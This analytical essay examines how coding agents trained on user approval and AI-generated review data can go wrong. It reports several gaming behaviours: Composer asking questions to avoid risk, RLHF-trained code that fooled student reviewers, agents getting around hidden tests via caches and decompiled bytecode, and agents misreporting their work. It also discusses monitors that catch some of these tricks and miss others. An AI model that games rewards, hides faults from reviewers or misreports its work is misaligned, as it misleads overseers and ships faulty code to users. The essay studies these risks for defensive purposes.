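Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor couldn't just penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

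Cursor had already published the arithmetic behind this kind of choice. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), describe training Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

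0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The model mostly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. Showing nothing works well for autocomplete, because the developer just keeps typing, but it's much less useful from an agent asked to do a job.

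For an agent, let a kept edit earn *g* and a rejected one cost *l*, while a question earns 0:

expected reward for editing = pg − (1 − p)l

Asking beats editing whenever *p* is below l / (g + l). The following table uses two made-up reward settings:

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Editing, if kept = +1 and rejected = −1 | Editing, if kept = 0 and rejected = −1 | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
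| 90% | +0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

With the first setting, the agent asks when its chance of success is below 50%, even if the request is clear and the task is just difficult. With the second, asking is better whenever success isn't certain. Cursor blames a quirk in its reward function but hasn't published the details. It reports that the incentive to ask "never reverses", which fits the second setting better.

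A better reward would score a question by the edit that follows it, minus a small cost *c* for interrupting the user:

expected reward for asking = p′g − (1 − p′)l − c

Here *p′* is the chance of success after the user has answered. Suppose the agent faces the 40% task under the first setting, with 0.1 deducted for asking. If the answer raises the chance of success to 80%, asking scores 0.5 and editing scores −0.2, so the agent should ask. If the answer adds nothing, asking scores −0.3, so the agent should edit without asking. The trainer would also have to count it as a failure when the user gives up after the question, or the agent could still avoid a penalty by asking something annoying.

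### How an agent could please reviewers

A reviewer with limited time approves code that looks right, so an agent trained on approvals could benefit from changing how its work looks. Some of the ways to do this have appeared in experiments or live training, while others remain conjecture:

| Way to gain approval | What it could look like in the upload case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid work that might fail | Ask another question instead of writing the retry code | Observed in Composer |
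| Make small or familiar changes | Add one retry and leave the weak error handling alone | Conjecture for pull requests |
| Write a persuasive description | State that the code "safely handles outages" | Descriptions have swayed AI reviewers, but it's conjecture that approval training teaches agents to write them |
| Follow a comment literally | Cap the retries in the function the reviewer named and leave the same bug in another | Conjecture as a result of approval training |
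| Hide what reviewers tend to question | Spread the retry logic over several nested loops | Observed in a 2024 experiment on small programs |
| Write more code than necessary | Add elaborate handling for errors that can't happen | Observed with AI judges of web pages |

The evidence for the last row comes from *The Verification Horizon*. When Alibaba's Qwen team rewarded web pages based on a judge that saw only the source code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. Code length stayed stable with a judge that saw what happened when a program clicked through the page.

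A model can also learn bad habits without any reward for approval. Google's model postponed work and deleted code because it had imitated past authors.

The best recent evidence on pull request descriptions concerns AI reviewers. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that carefully worded descriptions could make these reviewers miss known vulnerabilities, and that they caught all the relevant ones they had missed once the descriptions were removed. The paper is about attackers, who can keep rewording a description until it works. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning to win such a reviewer's approval could end up doing the same thing without anyone intending it.

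The closest evidence on human reviewers is Microsoft's experiment, in which labeling the author "junior" lowered ratings of identical code. The experiment didn't test how an agent's description of its own work affects ratings. Agents already misreport what they have done, and such misreporting accounted for more than a fifth of the complaint episodes in coding sessions. It's unclear how much of it, if any, comes from training on approval.

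### Approval rose while correctness barely changed

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this concern directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward usually comes from a model of people's judgments.

For their programming task, the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a small and now very old model, and a set of difficult algorithm problems. They didn't have enough human judgments to train on, so they simulated them. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

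Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed the problem's full set of tests, 34 on average.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
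| Incorrect programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to catch. Before training, they typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterward some passed all three to five of the student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students found them harder to read and relied more on tests. And they contained fewer of the obvious mistakes students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong answers to the same problem, only the later program fooled the student, even though it passed 26.8% of the full tests and the earlier one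 passed 58.3%.

The researchers also trained a version with a reward for passing all the tests. Its correctness improved, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. So the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was probably the cause.

In this half of the study, the model learned to pass weak tests, and people who used similar tests were then fooled. The model never received a human verdict during training, so the result does not prove that training on human approval teaches models to deceive reviewers, though it is sometimes read that way. A question-answering experiment in the same paper is closer to training on approval, because its rewards came from models of human judgments. In that experiment, approval rose by 6.0 points under one reward and 9.4 under another, again with little gain in correctness.

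Ten students are also a small sample, and a maintainer who knows the project should catch more than a student checking an unfamiliar algorithm. But agents now submit patches that nobody could check properly in ten minutes.

### Can users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that real users, who are trying to get something done, are "less forgiving" than a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempted exploit works like a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

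The argument is fairly convincing for the two exploits Cursor found. A user notices when the agent's tool call fails, or when it asks a third question instead of writing code. The argument is much weaker for faults users can't see, because then the reward doesn't capture what they want.

Suppose a server goes down for one hour a month. The endless retry will cause trouble during that hour, but Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The chance that the outage starts in the hour after the suggestion is about 1 in 720, or 0.14%.

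Now suppose users keep a short version with the endless retry 92% of the time, and a longer version with a cap on retries 90% of the time, because a few find the longer one fussy. With +1 for a kept edit and −1 for a rejected one, the short version averages 0.84 and the longer one 0.80. The longer version would earn the higher average only if the fault appeared in the first hour in more than 2% of cases. It appears in only 0.14%, so training favours the version with the bug.

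Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that the company looks for consistent movement across its live measures and doesn't optimise any single one. That should catch an agent that avoids complaints by not editing. But it can miss a fault that users don't notice, because such a fault can improve every measure together when users keep the code, complain less and get their answer sooner.

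In SWE-chat, code from vibe-coded sessions survived at a higher rate and had vulnerabilities more often, which is some evidence that people keep code with hidden faults. Users may also be seeing less of the code over time. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) points out that developers oversee the output of completion tools in detail, whereas agents like Cursor's work more autonomously. A Tab user typically sees a few lines before accepting them, while a Composer user may judge a change across many files by whether the program seems to work.

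Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result. That may help with requests the agent misunderstood, but not with the dead server unless somebody tests whether the server is running.

Training on users' reactions can still improve correctness. Alibaba's model passed more of SWE-bench's tests after training on engineers' remarks. But those remarks came from a fixed set of past sessions, so training couldn't reinforce new behavior that pleased the engineers. The result therefore doesn't rule out the risk that a model trained on live users' reactions would learn to win approval.

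### Checks outside the reward

The most direct defence is to test for things that users don't notice. For example, a test could simulate a dead server and fail any upload code that never stops retrying. The agent mustn't see the test, and the trainer should use different tests to decide whether a new version is ready for release. Wen and colleagues' full-test version is encouraging, although real projects rarely have 34 good tests for each request.

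Capable agents look for ways around hidden tests too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a project. In one case the model found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both cases with AI monitoring tools.

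The Qwen team's test-based training could also reward shortcuts. Agents retrieved a copy of the solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. The team's monitor decides what to penalise by checking each attempt's commands, network access and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads new attempts and adds any new tricks to the list. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of honest passes fell sharply late in training.

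But the same monitor determined which passes counted as honest in the final results, so a trick it missed would look like a real improvement. Finding such tricks would require a separate audit.

*Delayed checks* track whether merged code later needs a fix or gets reverted. They can catch faults that nobody noticed at first, but they are too slow for a five-hour loop. After 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions, and the feedback would apply to a model that no longer exists. The delayed results would probably work better as a check on the reward than as part of it. If versions with a higher Keep Rate also need more fixes a month later, the company should change the reward.

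An audit by people who didn't supply the reward could give an answer sooner. The auditors would read a random sample of edits that users had kept, without knowing which version of the agent wrote them and preferably before reading the agent's description. They would mainly track the share of these edits that are faulty. If that share and the Keep Rate both rise from one version to the next, the agent may be getting better at winning approval without getting better at the job. To calculate the measure that Wen and colleagues used, the share of faulty work that people approved, the auditors would also have to read edits that users had rejected.

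Such audits require checking many edits. Even with 1,000 edits from each of two versions and faults in about 10% of them, the margin of error on the difference in fault rates is about 2.6 percentage points. Nobody could check that many every five hours, but a monthly audit seems realistic for a company of Cursor's size.

The auditors also need a different way of checking, because new people can have the same blind spots. The students in the 2024 experiment hadn't supplied the reward either, but they were fooled because they wrote the same kind of simple tests that the reward had imitated. An auditor should therefore have more time, stronger tests or tools that ordinary reviewers don't use. Reading the model's internal activity may not be enough. A detector that does this had almost perfectly identified a model with a deliberately planted flaw, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their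 own model's misleading programs, it did little better than guessing.

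## AI reviewers and AI fixes inside the human record

A trainer who learns from code reviews usually assumes that a person wrote the comment, made the correction and closed the thread. An AI may now have done any of these, sometimes under a person's name. On GitHub:

- A reviewer can paste a chatbot's criticism into a comment, which then looks like any other comment from that account.
- A developer can apply a fix that Copilot suggested, and Copilot writes the commit message, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).
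- Copilot also closes its own comment threads if it judges that a later commit dealt with them.
- A "Fix with Copilot" button, which GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes, passes comments from Copilot's reviewer to Copilot's coding agent.
- Administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number a merge requires. This is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

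Codex's commits appear under the developer's login, so an exchange between two AI systems can look like one person's work.

### AutoCommenter learns from Google's reviewers

Google's AutoCommenter, an early AI reviewer, learned from human comments. Its team collected about 800,000 training examples from comments in which a person had linked to a page of coding guidelines (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*). The model reads a file and outputs a location and a link. For example, if the doc comment above a Go function called `Add` begins "Return a sum", the model should point to that function and link to the rule that doc comments start with the function's name. The developer sees a short summary of the linked page.

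The team tested the tool on themselves, then gave it to about 3,000 volunteers in July 2022. Within days, many complained about a rule on Python imports. The rule had changed in early 2022, but the training data included older comments that had correctly enforced the previous version. The team blocked the outdated predictions because retraining would have taken too long.

Developers could mark comments as useful or not, and the useful share stopped rising at around 54%. In April 2023, 15 other developers rated about 370 of the same comments without seeing the original feedback, and judged 60% useful. Some of the bad comments were correct but trivial, such as a request for a missing full stop. Others were systematic mistakes. For example, the model had learned that C++ programmers should prefer `push_back` to `emplace_back` when both do the same job, but it also gave this advice when the code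 needed `emplace_back`.

The team suppressed 22 guideline links and rewrote the summaries for the most common ones, which brought the share of useful comments to 80%. In a July 2023 experiment, a random half of Google's developers got AutoCommenter. The time they spent on reviews did not detectably change, and their coding speed improved slightly. The remaining developers got AutoCommenter in October.

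Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimate that code authors resolve about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments. In a sample of 6,000 comments, half no longer applied to the final code. In a manual check of 40 of those, the code author had fixed the problem in 80% of cases.

### How common AI reviews are, and how often people act on them

Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. Duma and colleagues found that in projects where both agents and people submit pull requests, AI wrote 56% of the review comments on those submitted by people.

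Other counts are much lower. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The share is about 35% in the data from Duma and colleagues, but that study covers better-known projects, which probably explains much of the gap. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that human comments outnumber bot comments for most agents. There is no single reliable figure for how much of the record is AI-written.

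The best comparison of how people respond comes from Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, who studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, looked at replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, while Cynthia and colleagues counted closed threads:

| Study | What counts as success | AI | Human |
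|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code reaches the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related code change follows without further discussion (human-written code) | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | not measured |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody closes the thread | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) | not measured |

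The 72.9% counts closed threads, so it doesn't measure how often people adopted Copilot's advice. A thread can be closed without any change to the code, and AI agents closed about 1,600 of the threads themselves. The figure from Lin and colleagues may be skewed because only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments got any reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

But the 16.6% understates how often AI reviewers are right. Zhong and colleagues read 383 discussions of AI suggestions that developers hadn't adopted. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of them, and in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way.

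AI suggestions are adopted less often than human ones, but there are so many of them that they still end up in the training data. Zhong and colleagues counted 88,011 code suggestions from AI and 25,673 from people. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones, so a dataset of every adopted suggestion from these projects would be about half AI-written. The share would be lower elsewhere, because the researchers chose projects that use AI reviewers heavily, but their data ends in November 2025 and the share may have grown since.

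### How a reviewing model's habit becomes a human preference

Suppose a reviewing model likes error handlers that catch every possible error, log it and carry on. This is sometimes sensible, but in an upload function it can hide a failed upload from the rest of the program. The numbers below are made up, except that the adoption rate is close to the one in Zhong's study:

1. A coding model writes 1,000 upload functions, and 100 of them have a catch-all handler.
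2. The reviewing model asks for one in the other 900.
3. Developers accept the suggestion one time in six, which adds 150 handlers under their own names.
4. The merged code now has 250 functions with the handler, so a new coding model that imitates it writes the handler 25% of the time.

If *h* is the share of functions with the handler and *a* is the adoption rate, each round gives

new *h* = *h* + *a*(1 − *h*)

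With *a* at one sixth, the share rises from 10% to 25%, 38%, 48% and then 57% over four rounds. By then most new upload functions have the handler, even though developers rejected five out of six of the reviewing model's suggestions to add it.

Preference training makes this worse. Each of the 150 accepted suggestions becomes a preference pair, with the handler version marked as better. The 750 refusals changed no code, so they produce no pairs. As a result, the handler version is preferred in every pair, even though the developers mostly disliked the handler.

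In practice people would also delete some of the handlers. If they removed one in six each round, the share would level off at 50%. Nobody seems to have measured such a loop in a deployed coding agent, but there is some evidence that it might make code longer and more complex. In Zhong's study, adopted AI suggestions added 0.24 lines of code on average, compared with 0.09 for human ones. They also made the code slightly more complex, while human suggestions made it slightly simpler.

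The spread of the handler is an example of *repeated errors*, where a model learns a bad habit from the previous one. A trainer who knows about the habit can at least search for it, as Google did with the advice on `push_back`.

*Lost variety* is harder to spot because every comment may be correct. 85 guideline links account for 90% of AutoCommenter's comments but only 35% of the human comments that link to a guideline. Training on the tool's comments would teach a narrower set of rules than training on the original reviews. Zhong and colleagues found a similar narrowing in the types of comment. Over 95% of AI comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, whereas 31% of human comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. People also adapt to the AI, as when Google's reviewers reworded their comments to get a better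 suggested edit.

*Shared blind spots* occur when the coding model and the reviewing model miss the same problem. If neither accounts for a server that stays down, the upload code gets no comment and looks fine. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot pull requests that had an AI review, so the conditions for this are common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't test whether it happens, because GitHub doesn't record which model is behind each product. They found that Copilot leaves more comments on its own agent's pull requests than on other agents' (2.35 against 1.49 on average). That doesn't look like automatic approval, but the pull requests may have differed, and a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss the important bug.

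### Research on models trained on model output

The best-known warning about this kind of loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). They trained several generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

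Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that people usually add model output to their existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error after *n* rounds grows in proportion to *n* if each round replaces the data. If the data accumulates, the error grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded. In later work, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, while Feng and colleagues found that filtering synthetic data with an imperfect checker can prevent the decline. Developers now often train on model output deliberately, as Zed does for its edit predictions.

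Keeping human data also helps in the upload example. If half of each training set is the original code, where 10% of functions have the handler, the share with the handler settles at about 23% instead of climbing towards 100%. But human data goes out of date. AutoCommenter's warnings about Python imports came from real human comments that were too old, so a trainer who relies on an archive from before AI reviewers will also preserve abandoned practices.

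### Keeping track of who wrote what

The easiest defence is to filter by account and by *commit trailers*, which are lines at the end of a commit message that can name an AI co-author. GitHub announced in November that software can now identify Copilot's review output (*Copilot code review*, 2026). Filtering catches AI that posts openly but misses AI text that people paste in, so Zhong and colleagues had to count anything from a human account as human. A squash merge can also remove the trailers.

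Even carefully built datasets label some agent pull requests as human. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests, about 16%, from AIDev's human sample because agents had made them, leaving 5,574. Strict rules can wrongly exclude agent pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb discarded 38% of their candidate agent pull requests, mostly because the only evidence was a branch name, and some of those were presumably genuine.

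A company that runs its own tools can instead log every suggestion its developers accept, which identifies one-click fixes that a commit history would credit to a person. The log will miss fixes that developers retype from a suggestion or get from another company's chatbot. It should also include refusals, which would supply the missing side of the preference data in the upload example. GitHub has offered a version of this since August 2026, letting people who close a Copilot comment mark it as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). But the choice is optional, and at Google only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review received explicit feedback.

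Another option is to reserve a random sample of pull requests for human review, with the AI comments hidden. Google briefly had something like this in 2023, when half of its developers worked without AutoCommenter. A reserved sample is the only one of these defences that could reveal a shared blind spot, because people might notice problems that the AI never mentions. But it takes reviewers' time, and they could still ask a chatbot for help. The code under review may also be AI-written, in which case only the review is human.

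Finally, the trainer can give AI-written examples less weight. If the 150 accepted handlers count half as much as other code, the next model writes the handler 19% of the time instead of 25%, so the habit spreads more slowly but doesn't stop. Weighting helps even less in preference training, since all 150 pairs still favour the handler. It also requires correct labels for which examples are AI-written, and it reduces the influence of good AI comments as much as bad ones.

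### When an AI comment is the better label

Trainers arguably shouldn't worry so much about who wrote a comment. Many human comments in the public datasets are too vague or irrelevant to train on, and human reviews are also incomplete. Vijayvergiya and colleagues point out that a reviewer may mention a problem once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, so the other instances look like acceptable code in the data. An AI reviewer can flag every instance, and it can also catch serious bugs. One comment that GitHub showcases is about a retry loop that could run forever, which is almost exactly the bug in the upload code.

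The argument is convincing for bugs like this. If a test that simulates a dead server confirms the fix, it makes little difference whether a person or a model first raised the problem. A checked AI comment is then a better label than a hurried "looks good to me". No published study seems to have compared a model trained on checked AI comments with one trained on ordinary human comments, though the comparison would be useful.

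A click on "apply" is a much weaker check, and many comments about design or style have no test to check them. The checker can also share the reviewing model's weaknesses. The AI agents that wrote Alenezi's second set of tests came from the same model family that assisted with the study, and Alenezi warns that they may have the same biases.

Checking also can't recover a comment that the AI never made. If no model flags the endless retry that occurs when the server stays down, a dataset of checked AI comments will omit it, even though the comments it contains are accurate. A hurried human reviewer who asks what happens when the server stays down, even badly, adds something the checked data lacks.
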